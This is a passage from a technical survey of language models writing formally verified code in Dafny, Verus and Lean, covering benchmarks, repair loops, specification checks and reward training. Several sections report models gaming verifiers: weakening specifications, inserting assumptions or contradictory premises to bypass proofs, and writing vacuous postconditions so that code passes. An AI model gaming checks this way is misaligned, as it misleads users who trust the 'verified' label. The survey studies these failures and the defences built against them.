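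That extra work makes the result more trustworthy. Lean's kernel, a small program at its core, rechecks every step, so a bug in a tactic can't make a false theorem pass. Dafny's verdict depends on Z3, which is a large program. *ALGOVERI* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out that Z3 has a history of bugs.

### AxDafny

AxDafny, built by the company Axiomatic AI, automates the cycle of rejection and repair in Dafny. Its design comes from the Lean system by Requena and colleagues, which had beaten repeated single attempts on cost. A round works like this:

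1. A model receives the Dafny file and notes from earlier rounds, and returns a complete file with code and annotations.
2. The system checks that the original `requires` and `ensures` lines are still there. It also rejects commands that bypass the proof, such as `assume`, which makes Dafny accept a statement without proving it.
3. Dafny tries to verify the file and reports which checks failed and on which lines, in some cases with a counterexample.
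4. A second model looks for cheating that the fixed checks miss, such as rewriting a definition so that it is always true.
5. If the file fails, the next prompt includes the whole attempt and the errors. A separate call to the model condenses the lessons from all earlier attempts into the notes.

The model gets up to 20 attempts. Steps 2 and 4 are there because changing the specification can be easier than fixing the code. The off-by-one sum is correct for n = 0, so if the model added `requires n == 0`, Dafny would accept the faulty code. Step 2 as described would miss this because all the original lines would still be in the file, so the second model would have to catch it.

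Breen and colleagues first tested AxDafny on DafnyBench, which takes 782 verified programs and removes their invariants and assertions. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, AxDafny restored enough of them to verify 725 programs (92.7%), compared with 68.5% for a single attempt by the same model. With GPT-5.5, it raised the share verified from 54.6% to 88.9%. Most of the gain came within five rounds.

In the second test, the model had to write both the code and the proof for 250 competition problems. AxDafny verified 75% of the easy ones, 52% of the medium ones and 28% of the hard ones, or 56.4% overall. GPT-5.5 reached 11.6% in a single attempt. DafnyBench programs are known to be correct, so a rejection always means the proof is incomplete. In this test, a rejection can also mean the code has a bug, which may partly explain why the model kept gaining from later rounds.

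Neither comparison shows how much the error messages helped, because the baseline had one attempt and AxDafny had 20. A fair test would give the baseline 20 fresh attempts.

The team also translated the verified programs into Python and ran them on the competition's tests. Of the 127 easy and medium programs, only 38 passed. The other 89 ran out of time or memory rather than giving wrong answers. The specifications set no limit on running time, so the model could pick a slow algorithm that was easy to prove correct. The Python code that Dafny generates for sets and maps is also slow. *P³* reports the same problem in Lean, where agents sometimes satisfy a specification with a program that takes exponential time.

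### The same algorithms in three languages

The vericoding benchmark by Bursuc and colleagues is the usual reference point for comparing the languages. In September 2025, the team tested nine models on a large part of its 12,504 specifications. Each model had five attempts per task, or ten on one difficult set, and received the error messages after each failure.

| Language | Solved by at least one of nine models | Best single model |
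|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 82.2% | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) |
| Verus | 44.3% | 30.9% (GPT-5) |
| Lean | 26.8% | 17.9% (GPT-5) |

The first column, which people often quote, describes nine models together. The team suggests that Verus is harder because it has fixed-size integers and models have seen less Verus code. It suspects that the models' training in Lean focused on mathematics rather than programs. The models also saw what remained to be proved only five times per task, whereas a person writing Lean sees it after every step.

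Part of the gap could also come from the tasks, which weren't the same in every language. Zhao and colleagues removed that problem in AlgoVeri, published in February 2026. Experts wrote specifications with the same meaning in Dafny, Verus and Lean for 77 textbook algorithms, such as sorting, heaps, red-black trees and maximum flow. In the table, the first figure in each cell is the share of programs that verified. The second is the share that verified and that another model judged to implement the requested algorithm.

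| Model | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, up to 15 repairs | 55.8% / 40.3% | 26.0% / 24.7% | 9.1% / 7.8% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex, up to 8 repairs | 49.4% / 42.9% | 14.3% / 11.7% | 23.4% / 11.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, ten runs of up to 15 repairs | 44.2% / 28.6% | 13.0% / 10.4% | 26.0% / 14.3% |

Dafny was the easiest language for every model. Lean was the hardest only for Gemini, and the other two models verified more programs in Lean than in Verus. Zhao and colleagues nevertheless rank Lean as the hardest.

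The drop between the two figures is sometimes large. Gemini wrote 43 Dafny programs that passed verification, but the judge rejected 12 of them. Some used a contradictory assumption to bypass the proof. Others implemented something simpler than the task asked for, such as a union-find structure (which keeps track of which items belong to the same group) without the step that makes it fast.

Gemini's errors also differed by language. In Dafny, syntax and type errors mostly disappeared within a few rounds, so the model could spend the remaining rounds on invariants and logic. In Verus, these errors persisted through all 15 rounds, probably because the code has to satisfy both Rust's strict rules and Verus's own. In Lean, the model often cited theorems that don't exist and often misapplied the real ones it found.

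In all three languages, scores were low on algorithms whose correctness depends on a property of the whole data structure. In a red-black tree, for example, it is fairly easy to prove that one rotation keeps the items in order, but much harder to prove that an insertion keeps the entire tree balanced. Scores on graph algorithms were close to zero.

AlgoVeri also compares repair with fresh attempts. Over 15 rounds of repair, Gemini's score in Dafny nearly tripled, while GPT-OSS-120B stopped improving after about three rounds. When Zhao and colleagues gave GPT-OSS the same total number of generations for both methods, repair did no better than fresh attempts and often did worse. They ran this test only on GPT-OSS, so it doesn't show whether Gemini would have gained as much from the same number of fresh attempts.

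Erfan and colleagues found that GPT-OSS-120B went from solving none of 11 competition problems to solving nine once it had the function's signature and Dafny's error messages. But the models in that study wrote their own specifications, and 11 problems is a very small test.

### The newest scores

Scores in Lean have risen sharply since then. Yao (2026) reports in *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* that GPT-5.4 solved 95.0% of 423 Lean tasks from the vericoding benchmark. These tasks appear to come from three of the benchmark's sources, on which GPT-5 averaged about 22% in 2025.

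Much of that gain came from how the models were run. When Yao repeated the 2025 procedure with newer models and no step-by-step reasoning, the closed American models did about as well as their predecessors. Scores rose sharply when the models worked as agents that could search Lean's mathematical library, and kept rising as the agents were allowed more calls to the model. The 95.0% score took up to 50 calls per task, compared with five in most of the original tests.

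*Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues, October 2026) introduced EasyProver, an Amazon system that runs Claude Fable 5 without extra training. For each of the 189 tasks in VERINA, it produced a proof or a disproof that Lean accepted. The best single model in the 2025 vericoding tests had solved 15.3% of the VERINA tasks in Lean, but it also had to write the programs, while EasyProver only had to prove or disprove a fixed statement.

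With the old benchmarks nearly solved, the team built a harder one. A model writes Rust solutions to LeetCode problems, a tool called Aeneas translates them into Lean, and another model writes statements about them to prove. The translation keeps awkward details of real code, such as fixed-size integers, casts between number types and operations that can fail. EasyProver proved 52.7% of a sample of 2,000 statements, with 30 minutes for each. The process deliberately generates some false statements, which EasyProver should disprove, so that figure may understate how many it could settle.

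Proving properties of existing code has also become cheap. Lwin (2026), in *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification*, tested agents on 100 proof tasks from 11 Lean projects, including compilers and type systems. OpenAI's Codex agent, running GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 93 for a total of $69. Lwin's framework adds search tools, a fresh reviewer for each proof and an automatic instruction to continue after a failure. With the framework, Codex solved all 100 for $62. Claude Opus 5 solved all 100 without it, for $135.

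The scores for these three runs fall to 82, 88 and 89 under a stricter rule about what a proof may assume. Some of the projects contain unproved statements, and any proof that relies on one fails under this rule. The software around the model also had a large effect on the scores. GPT-5.6 Sol solved only 67 of the tasks when run in OpenCode, an open-source agent.

### Checking the model's own reasoning

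Dafny's error message identifies the failed check, but not the reasoning error that led the model to write the wrong invariant. *Guiding LLM-based Loop Invariant Synthesis via Feedback on Local Reasoning Errors* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) looks for that error by checking the model's explanation as well as its answer.

The tool Loris finds invariants for C programs with a single loop. In one example, j counts up from 1 while it is at most m, and each pass either adds 1 to a or subtracts 1 from it. The task is to prove that a ends up between −m and m. GPT-4o correctly proposed that a always lies between −(j − 1) and j − 1 and that j is at least 1, but it left out the upper limit on j, so the proof failed at the last step.

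Loris then did the following:

1. It asked the model to prove the failed check in ordinary language, step by step. The model wrote that the loop ends with j > m, and then substituted j = m + 1.
2. A separate session of the model translated each step into a logical implication. This one became "if j > m, then j = m + 1".
3. Z3 tested each implication and found that this one was false, since j could also be m + 2.
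4. Loris told the model which step was wrong and why. The model added the invariant j ≤ m + 1, and the proof went through.

This is the same gap as leaving `i <= n` out of the sum. When told only that its invariants were true but not sufficient, the model replaced the good invariant with −m ≤ a ≤ m. That is the property it was supposed to prove, and a pass through the loop doesn't preserve it.

Li and colleagues ran Loris on 460 programs and compared it with two earlier tools, LaM4Inv and Clause2Inv. Both earlier tools give the model counterexamples and use symbolic methods to combine its partly correct answers into a complete one. With GPT-4.1, Loris solved 445 programs in at least one of five runs, compared with 414 for LaM4Inv and 409 for Clause2Inv. Its average success rate was 93.1%, compared with 84.6% for LaM4Inv and 84.9% for Clause2Inv. On 50 harder programs with non-linear arithmetic,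 Loris solved 45, LaM4Inv solved 25 and Clause2Inv solved 42.

All three tools had the same limits on time and tokens, but Loris used more of them. With GPT-4.1, Loris used about 11,000 tokens per success, four times as many as Clause2Inv, but this cost only about four cents. With the weaker GPT-4o mini, Clause2Inv had a slightly higher success rate.

For 140 of the 445 programs, GPT-4.1's first answer was wrong in all five runs, and it succeeded only after feedback. This is better evidence that feedback helps than a comparison with one attempt, because it includes five fresh starts. Still, the feedback runs could continue for several rounds, and the main results don't include a version of Loris that reports only which check failed. The evidence that pointing to the exact step helps therefore comes partly from examples like the one above.

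The translation into logic isn't fully reliable. In a manual check, 90 of 108 translated steps (83.3%) were correct. A wrong translation can produce a false error report or hide a real error, but it can't cause wrong invariants to be accepted, because a separate verifier, Frama-C, still has to approve the final invariants.

Loris helps least when the model has misunderstood the program as a whole. In one task, the key step was proving that a branch inside a loop could never run. GPT-4.1 assumed that the branch could run, and corrections to individual steps never led it to question that assumption. In other cases, when an invariant failed, GPT-4.1 weakened it until it was true but useless.

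### Search guided by partial proofs

A verifier can often check part of a program or proof before the rest exists. A system can therefore keep the parts that pass and retry only the others, instead of repairing a failed attempt or starting again.

Checking a proof in parts can greatly reduce how much the model has to write. Suppose a proof has five parts and the model gets each one right half the time. A complete attempt succeeds once in 32 tries, so the model would write 160 parts on average. If the verifier can check each part separately, the model needs about two tries for each, or ten parts in total.

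*VerMCTS* (2024) describes an early system based on this idea. It uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method from game-playing programs that builds a tree of partial solutions and divides its effort between promising branches and neglected ones. The language model proposes ways to continue a program, and the verifier's result on the unfinished program determines where the search goes next.

The Dafny blog describes a simpler version called dafny-annotator. A model suggests five annotations, and the tool tries them at every possible place in the program and keeps the first one that Dafny can prove. It repeats this up to five times. On the sum from 0 to n, it could find the two invariants one at a time, because Dafny can prove each without the other.

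Some invariants can only be proved together, so a search that adds one at a time would reject them all. Others, such as `i >= 0` in the sum, are easy to prove but don't help, so a partial check can show that a step is valid but not that it is useful.

A rejection from the verifier can mean several things, so *SKILLFORGE* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) sorts each Dafny failure into one of four categories: a missing invariant, a gap in the specification, an error in the code or a type error. Each category has its own prompt, so when an invariant is missing, SKILLFORGE requests one and leaves the rest of the program alone. It does not use tree search.

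They tested it with GPT-5.5 on 178 tasks described in English:

| Method | Verified at first attempt | Verified in the end | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain repair, up to 5 rounds | 58.4% | 73.6% | 6,400 |
| Tree search over repairs, 50 tries | 66.3% | 84.3% | 14,200 |
| SkillForge, up to 5 rounds | 71.3% | 91.6% | 4,600 |

SkillForge started with an advantage because it drafts a specification before writing any code. Of the programs that failed at first, it fixed 71%, compared with 53% for tree search and 37% for plain repair. Choosing the repair prompt at random instead of by category lowered the final score from 91.6% to 79.8%, so choosing by category does seem to matter.

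These figures need some caution because the team built its own versions of the competing methods, and the paper describes one of them, Laurel, as a tree search in one place and as a tool for generating assertions in another. SkillForge also writes the specification itself and can change it during repair, so some of its successes are programs verified against the wrong specification. Only 86.5% of its programs both verified and matched a reference solution.

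EasyProver lets the language model direct the search. An agent can start other agents to try different strategies or prove smaller results, and each returns only what it found, such as a finished proof or a counterexample. The first agent uses these results to decide what to pursue, without reading the failed attempts behind them. EasyProver's hardest proofs took more than 300 agents.

Yao most directly tested whether search improves on a strong, plain agent that simply keeps working. One design split the work among several agents and chose which to continue. It solved a wider range of medium-difficulty tasks than the plain agent and used fewer tokens. The plain agent did better on the hardest tasks, which Yao attributes to its working without interruption. An agent that edits a file and runs Lean on it can keep the lemmas it has proved, so it gets some of the benefit of search without a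 separate program directing it.

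## What a verified label leaves unproved: checking the specification

Proof is no longer the hard part for short programs. In *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 5.5 proved that 1,007 Rust programs meet their specifications. It proved all 1,325 of the required theorems in Lean, at a median cost of $1.20 each. The programs come from a benchmark of competitive programming problems introduced five months earlier in *VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026). GPT-5.5, the best model at the time, proved 13.8% of them in a single attempt.

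Those conditions were much harder, because Opus 5.5 could run Lean without limit. On a sample of 200 problems, GPT-5.5 reached 20.5% with ten fresh attempts and 48.5% with ten rounds of repair. Repair was clearly better for this frontier model, although Xie and colleagues counted attempts rather than tokens.

In both studies, experts had already reviewed the specification the model received, and the model wasn't allowed to change it. Serbanuta and colleagues leave open how well their results carry over to their customers' code, where someone has to write the specification from scratch. If a model writes it, the result can be what researchers call a vacuous proof, one that is valid but shows almost nothing about whether the program does its job.

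### Three questions about a verified program

Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, argue that a single "verified" percentage mixes up three questions:

1. Did the verifier accept the program?
2. Does the proof refer to the specification?
3. Does the specification capture what the user asked for?

Their example is a method that should return the largest number in a list. This Dafny version fits their description. The specification is a predicate, a named condition that is either true or false:

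```dafny
predicate MaxCorrect(nums: seq<int>, r: int)
{
  r in nums && forall x :: x in nums ==> x <= r
}

method Max(nums: seq<int>) returns (r: int)
  requires |nums| > 0
{
  r := 0;
}
```

`MaxCorrect` is a good specification. It requires r to be in the list and no element to be larger than r. But the method never uses it and has no `ensures` line, so Dafny has nothing to prove about the result and accepts the method even though it returns 0 for [5, 3, 7].

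If someone adds `ensures MaxCorrect(nums, r)`, Dafny rejects the method, as it should. But suppose the model had written a weaker predicate:

```dafny
predicate MaxCorrect(nums: seq<int>, r: int)
{
  r >= 0
}
```

The method now passes even with the `ensures` line, but it still returns 0 for [5, 3, 7]. The proof does refer to the specification, but the specification is wrong. The specification is also too strict for some lists, such as [−4, −2]. The largest number there is −2, so Dafny would reject a correct method for returning a negative number.

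The team wrote an automatic check for the second question and called it the ensures-binding gate. It checks that at least one `ensures` clause names a predicate or function from the specification file, and takes less than 10 milliseconds. Breen and colleagues' system, AxDafny, has similar checks for missing and trivially true postconditions.

### Verified Python without visible Dafny

Vempaty and colleagues first applied the gate to a pipeline that Li, Zetzsche and Somayyajula (2025) describe in *Dafny as Verification-Aware Intermediate Language for Code Generation*. It is meant to give users verified Python without ever showing them Dafny:

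1. The user describes the program in ordinary language.
2. The model writes a Dafny specification and explains it to the user in plain words. They revise it until the user agrees.
3. The model writes the code and the proof, and keeps revising them until Dafny accepts.
4. Dafny generates extra tests, and its compiler translates the program into Python.

A demonstration by Li and colleagues shows why the user's agreement matters. They asked a model for a sequence in which each number is the sum of the previous three, with starting values for f(0), f(1) and f(2), but deliberately mistyped the rule as f(n) = f(n − 1) + f(n − 2) + f(n − 4). Under that rule, f(3) depends on f(−1), which doesn't exist. The model added a fourth starting value, f(3) = 1, and its explanation to the user described this value as implied by the request. The new definition passed verification, but it described the wrong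 sequence. Because the explanation included the extra value, the user had a chance to notice the typo and correct it.

The original prototype, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved 77% of HumanEval, compared with 86% when the same model wrote Python directly. It never produced a verified program for 20 of the 164 tasks, and using ordinary Python for those would have raised the total to about 88%.

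Vempaty and colleagues rebuilt the pipeline with Claude Opus 4.7 and ran it ten times on every task in three Python benchmarks.

| | HumanEval | LeetCodeDataset | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of programs Dafny accepted | 99.1% | 97.2% | 92.2% |
| Share of accepted programs with any postcondition | 5.3% | 9.6% | 10.9% |
| Share of accepted programs that passed the gate | 1.9% | 2.7% | 2.3% |

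On HumanEval, 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition. For these, Dafny had proved little more than that the program ends and never does anything undefined, such as reading past the end of a list. That is useful, but most people would expect "verified" to mean more.

Dafny accepted 1,625 of the 1,640 HumanEval programs, but only 1,270 of the 1,640 passed the larger set of tests in HumanEval+, so at least 355 accepted programs, more than a fifth, failed a test. Some of these may have failed even though their algorithms were correct, because the Python that Dafny's compiler generates can be slow or use unusual data types.

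On HumanEval's standard tests, 80.2% of programs with a postcondition passed, compared with 94.2% of programs without one. This doesn't show that writing postconditions lowers the pass rate, because the model may have written them mostly for harder tasks.

### What the 1.9% figure can show

Vempaty and colleagues concede that the prompt encouraged this result. The worked example in Li and colleagues' prompt has sample inputs and outputs in `expect` statements but no postcondition. Dafny assumes `expect` statements are true during verification and checks them only when the program runs. Opus 4.7 followed the example's pattern. Elsewhere in their paper, Li and colleagues give the method for their number sequence a proper postcondition, so the design allows for one. A prompt with better examples might have produced far more postconditions, but the audit doesn't report a test of one.

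The team also concedes that a program can fail the gate and still have a meaningful proof. For example, the method in the last section that adds the numbers up to n would fail because its formula isn't in a named predicate, even though its postcondition, `s == n * (n + 1) / 2`, determines the answer completely. But a predicate that is always true would pass. The 1.9% therefore depends heavily on how a programmer organises the files. The 94.7% is stronger evidence, because Dafny can't have proved that a method's result is correct if the method has no postcondition.

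### Verified Rust programs that failed their tests

The audit grew out of the team's work on its pipeline, VCG, in which separate agents plan the program, write the specification, write the code and prove it. A component counts as verified only if Dafny accepts it and it passes the gate. VCG then translates it into the target language.

The VCG evaluation covered two Rust benchmarks. A program counted as fully verified if every component in it was verified. On a Rust version of MBPP, 124 of 1,080 fully verified programs (11.48%) failed hidden tests. On the LeetCode problems in VeriContest, 229 of 1,545 (14.82%) failed.

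A weak specification is the obvious explanation when a verified program fails tests, but there are others. Dafny verified the Dafny code, while the tests ran a Rust translation. The translator could have a bug, and so could the code that passes inputs to the program and reads its outputs. The system might have combined correct components in the wrong way, or some tests might be wrong. A correct program can also be too slow, as many of AxDafny's verified programs were. Vempaty and colleagues don't report how many failures each cause explains.

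### Testing a postcondition with wrong answers

Xie and colleagues built Post2Exe, a tool that tests a specification directly. It turns a postcondition into a small program that takes an input and a proposed output and checks whether the postcondition allows that output. For the list [5, 3, 7], a good postcondition allows 7 and rejects 0, 5 and 8. The weak version, `r >= 0`, allows all four. A postcondition that only required r to be at least as large as every element would reject 0 and 5 but allow 8, so the test needs to include several kinds of wrong answer.

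The wrong answers come from three sources. A language model writes five subtly broken versions of the correct program, a mutation tool makes small mechanical changes to the code, and a script alters correct outputs directly. The median VeriContest problem has 2,610 wrong answers and about 270 right ones.

One faulty specification was for a function that finds the first and last positions of a number in a sorted list, or returns [−1, −1] if the number isn't there. The specification had rules for results of −1 and for results of zero or more, but none for other negative numbers, so it allowed [−9, −8].

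GPT-5.3-Codex drafted most of the benchmark's specifications, and 132 of the 1,006 needed correcting. Post2Exe found 60 of the faults. It can't handle about 15% of the postconditions, such as those about infinitely many values, so two experts reviewed each of those. They initially disagreed on 21 of the 152, and ten of those 21 were incomplete.

Vempaty and colleagues applied Post2Exe, along with a check on preconditions, to the VCG programs for LeetCode problems that had passed the hidden tests.

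| Stage | Programs | Share of attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Attempted | 6,870 | 100% |
| Fully verified | 1,545 | 22.49% |
| Also passed the hidden tests | 1,316 | 19.16% |
| Also passed the checks on the specification | 535 | 7.79% |

The published end-to-end rates on the same part of the benchmark are 5.51% for GPT-5.5 and 1.88% for Opus 4.7. Those models had to write everything in one attempt, while VCG could repair its work, so the comparison doesn't show that VCG is the better design.

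Only 35% of the fully verified programs passed all the later checks. Another 781, about half of the verified programs, passed the hidden tests but failed the checks on their specifications. Some of those failures may be harmless, because the checks require a precondition to be equivalent to the official one. A program would fail if its proof also covered lists longer than the problem allows.

### Weak specifications are easier to prove

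Xie and colleagues also had models write the specification, code and proof for the function that finds a number's first and last positions. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a correct search, but its only postcondition was `result.len() == 2`, which requires only that the result have two entries. Verus accepted the proof, and the code passed every test. GPT-5.5 wrote a much fuller specification, but Verus rejected its proof. A system that kept only what the verifier accepted would have chosen the nearly empty specification over the better one.

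This effect can be large. Suppose a model writes a full specification half the time and a trivial one the other half. It proves its program against 20% of the full specifications and 95% of the trivial ones. Then 83% of the accepted programs have a trivial specification. If the model gets better at proving and succeeds with 95% of the full ones too, the share falls to 50%. Better proving can't lower it further, because the model still writes a trivial specification half the time.

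In Xie and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.5 wrote a correct specification for 57% of the problems and Opus 4.7 for 27%. Many of the failures were syntax errors, which a compiler would catch. Of the specifications without syntax errors, about 83% of GPT-5.5's and 42% of Opus 4.7's were correct. The incorrect ones are more dangerous than syntax errors, because a verifier will check a program against them without detecting the mistake.

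Models seem to do much better starting from a formal specification than from English. For their proofs in Lean, Serbanuta and colleagues had to restate every VeriContest specification in a different notation. A program converted 768 of them, and Opus 5.5 wrote the other 239. Tests and reviews found no errors, though an agent did much of the reviewing.

### Clover's consistency checks

Sun, Sheng and colleagues (2023), in *Clover*, look for faulty specifications by comparing three things: the code, its annotations (here, the preconditions and postconditions) and a description in English. If only one of them contains a mistake, it should conflict with the others. Clover runs six checks:

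- **Code against annotations:** Dafny checks that the code satisfies the annotations.
- **Annotations to code:** GPT-4 writes new code from the annotations alone, and Clover compares the two programs on five inputs.
- **Description to code:** GPT-4 writes new code from the description, and Clover compares the programs in the same way.
- **Description to annotations:** GPT-4 writes new annotations from the description, and Dafny tries to prove that they are equivalent to the originals.
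- **Annotations to description:** GPT-4 writes a new description from the annotations, and a separate call to GPT-4 judges whether it matches the original.
- **Code to description:** GPT-4 does the same, starting from the code.

Clover should catch both faulty versions of the maximum method. Whether the postcondition is missing or requires only `r >= 0`, GPT-4 would write much stronger annotations from the description, and Dafny couldn't prove them equivalent to the originals.

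Clover was tested on 60 textbook programs and four deliberately faulty versions of each. Dafny accepted all the faulty versions because their code still satisfied their annotations. Clover accepted 45 of the correct programs (75%) with one try per check and 52 (87%) with up to ten. It rejected all 240 faulty versions in both cases. Most of the rejections of correct programs came from GPT-4's Dafny syntax errors.

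The comparison that used Dafny was far more reliable than the one that used GPT-4's judgment. With ten tries, rebuilding the annotations from the description and comparing them with the originals in Dafny alone rejected 204 of the 240 faulty versions. Rebuilding the description from the annotations and having GPT-4 compare it with the original rejected only 78, because GPT-4 often failed to notice when a description left something out.

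Clover also worked on programs the team hadn't written. Of 33 suitable programs in a published Dafny dataset, it accepted 24, all of them correct. Six of the nine it rejected were faulty. Five of these had a description that contradicted the precondition, and the sixth had a postcondition that was too weak.

Stanford AI Lab's *Clover*, a shorter account of the work, describes the method as reducing correctness to consistency. The code, annotations and description can be consistent but wrong if they all contain the same mistake. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that Clover can't detect an edge case all three miss. They expected this to be rare and left such programs out of the test set, so the perfect rejection rate doesn't cover them. Clover also needs a description precise enough to determine one correct output for every input, and ordinary requests often aren't that precise.

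### Astrogator's readable specifications

Councilman, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts*, leave the final check to the user. Their system, Astrogator, verifies programs in Ansible, a language for setting up and managing servers. It uses specifications called formal queries, which look almost like English:

```text
move file from remote "/scratch/file.txt" to remote "/home/user/data.txt"
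```

The user confirms that the query is what they want, and Astrogator then checks the program against it. Queries leave out technical details that the user might not know. For example, a query to install the Python library NumPy just contains `install numpy`. Astrogator's database of package names provides the right one for Debian Linux, `python3-numpy`.

Six models wrote 1,260 programs for 21 tasks, and 334 of the programs worked. Astrogator accepted 277 of the working programs (83%) and rejected 856 of the 926 faulty ones (92%). About 80% of the programs it accepted were correct, compared with 27% of all the programs.

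The team wrote the queries by hand, so these results measure only the verifier, not how often a model would write the right query or how often a user would notice a wrong one. Councilman and colleagues doubt that the approach would work as well for a general-purpose language such as C or Python, where queries would probably need either more technical detail or a narrower range of tasks.

### When the code and the specification share a mistake

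When a model writes both the code and the specification, the verifier can catch a slip such as a wrong sign, because the slip usually affects only one of them and the two no longer agree. But if the model misreads the request, the code and the specification are wrong in the same way, so the verifier finds no conflict.

Suppose a model misreads one request in ten, and makes a slip in one program in ten and one specification in ten. These errors are independent. Without a verifier, 81% of its programs are right. If the verifier catches every slip, 90% of the accepted programs are right, and the remaining errors all come from misreadings.

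Having a different model write the specification from the original request helps only if the two models misread requests in different ways. One of Astrogator's tasks suggests that they may not. The request was to copy a file from one path to another. The team meant both paths to be on the server, but all six models assumed that the file was on the computer running Ansible, and none of their 60 programs was right.

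The request was ambiguous, and the models' interpretation was reasonable because it matches the default behaviour of Ansible's copy command. But a seventh model writing the specification would probably have interpreted the request the same way, and the verifier would then have accepted the wrong programs.

Astrogator accepted 49 of the 60 programs even though a person had written the query. It lets a program depend on conditions that the query doesn't mention, and these programs would give the right result if both computers had the same file. Astrogator lists such assumptions for the user to approve, but the team skipped that step in its tests. This one task accounts for most of the 70 faulty programs that Astrogator accepted.

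VCG's results can't show how common shared misreadings are, because the team ran Post2Exe only on programs that had passed the hidden tests. Running it on the 229 that failed would help to separate the causes:

- If the postcondition rejects the program's wrong answer, the specification did its job, and the fault is probably in the translation or the test set-up.
- If it allows both the wrong answer and the right one, the specification is too weak.
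- If it allows the wrong answer and rejects the right one, the code and the specification share a mistake.

This evidence suggests that a model can write both the code and the specification and use the verifier to correct its slips, but it needs outside information to find its misreadings. Sample inputs and outputs from the user can provide some of this information, as can a plain explanation of the specification. Such an explanation revealed the invented starting value in Li and colleagues' demonstration.

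### Where cheap proofs leave the difficulty

In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to specification and modelling. They wrote the article for Runtime Verification, a company that does this kind of work, so they have an interest in the conclusion. They acknowledge that AI-written proofs can be useful, citing an Anthropic engineer who had Opus 5.5 formalise a software kit in Lean, which led to 16 sets of bug fixes. But they argue that finding bugs this way doesn't show that the remaining code is correct.

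The proof is about a mathematical model of the code, which may not match the code itself. If a language model reads a program and writes the mathematical model, it can leave out an error path, and the proof won't reveal the omission. In one case, researchers asked Claude to model how the database Etcd keeps its copies in agreement. Claude produced essentially the textbook version of the algorithm from the original paper. This version passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's code.

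Tolmach and Klaus recommend translating the code mechanically and then running the original and the translation on the same inputs. Serbanuta and colleagues did both, using existing tools to translate the Rust into Lean and then running 105 of the translated programs on 19,555 test cases. Every result matched the original. They had to rewrite parts of 27 problems by hand or with a model before the tools could process them, so even a mechanical translation needed some checking.

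A specification can also fail to match what the user wants. In an example from Tolmach and Klaus, a model had to translate into Lean the deliberately false statement that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The correct value is 9 × 5 = 45. The model's translation made x a natural number (0, 1, 2 and so on). No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and in logic anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false statement became provable. Similarly, a precondition that no input can satisfy would let an incorrect program pass verification.

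Writing a specification also involves decisions that a proof can't settle and that someone has to make before a prover can help. For a queue that several parts of a program use at once, these include whether items must come out in the order they went in, which operations another part can interrupt, and what happens when memory runs out.

The VeriContest results fit this argument but don't show how much difficulty remains. Opus 5.5 proved every theorem, but the low scores for writing specifications come from GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, and newer models may well write better specifications. Using a model to check the specifications doesn't yet fully solve the problem. In a study that Tolmach and Klaus cite, AI judges missed a quarter of the faults in specifications written for Verus.

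Having people check specifications also takes time. The median VeriContest specification is 26 lines, compared with 33 for the program, so reading it isn't much quicker than reading the code. Expert review took about seven minutes per problem, so reviewing the 1,007 specifications would take nearly 120 hours, more than three times as long as Opus 5.5 took to write the proofs.

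## Training a model with the verifier as its reward

Most of the systems so far leave the model unchanged. If it needs five rounds to find a loop invariant for one program, it will need about as many for a similar program later. Developers can also use the verifier's results to train the model, so that more of its programs are correct on the first attempt.

### From a verdict to a better model

The usual method is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training makes its successful attempts more likely. With a program verifier, it works like this:

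1. The model gets a task, such as a Dafny specification with an empty method, and writes several programs for it, typically four or eight.
2. The verifier checks each program.
3. An accepted program earns a reward of 1 and a rejected program earns 0.
4. The training software compares each reward with the average for that task. It then adjusts the model's weights to make the programs with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely.
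5. The updated model moves on to the next batch of tasks.

GRPO, a common algorithm for step 4, subtracts the group's average from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight programs pass, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each accepted program gets +1.73 and each rejected one gets −0.58. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the task.

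Tan (2026) works out how often this happens in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, a master's thesis at MIT. If each program passes with probability p, a group of K programs contains both passes and failures with probability

1 − pᴷ − (1 − p)ᴷ.

With eight programs, this is 99% when p is 0.5, 57% when p is 0.1 and under 8% when p is 0.01. A model that rarely succeeds therefore wastes most of its training attempts. One remedy is to start with easier tasks, which the model solves some of the time, and move to harder ones as it improves. Another is to give partial credit for programs that fail.

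### Partial credit for unfinished proofs

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, trained Qwen models with 1.7 to 35 billion parameters, using detailed partial credit as the reward. The Dafny verifier checked solutions to tasks from DafnyBench, and Nagini, a verifier for Python, checked solutions to tasks from SWE-Proof. SWE-Proof takes 500 resolved issues from real Python projects and expresses the behaviour each fix requires as a small program with a specification.

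Each task has a fixed specification. Depending on the task, the model either adds the missing proof annotations to code that is already correct or writes both the code and the proof. It has up to 20 turns, in which it can run the verifier, run the program and submit any number of times. Only its best submission counts.

A verifier breaks a proof into obligations, such as showing that a postcondition holds or that an array index is in range. The system counts each task's obligations before the model starts and scores a submission by the weighted share it proves. When the model writes the code, postconditions have a weight of 1, preconditions and safety checks 0.5, and loop invariants and termination 0.25. Suppose a task has two postconditions and two preconditions, and a program fails one postcondition. It has proved half the postconditions and all the preconditions, so its score is (1 × 0.5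 + 0.5 × 1) / 1.5, or about 0.67. Because the count is fixed, the model can't raise its score by adding trivial invariants and proving them.

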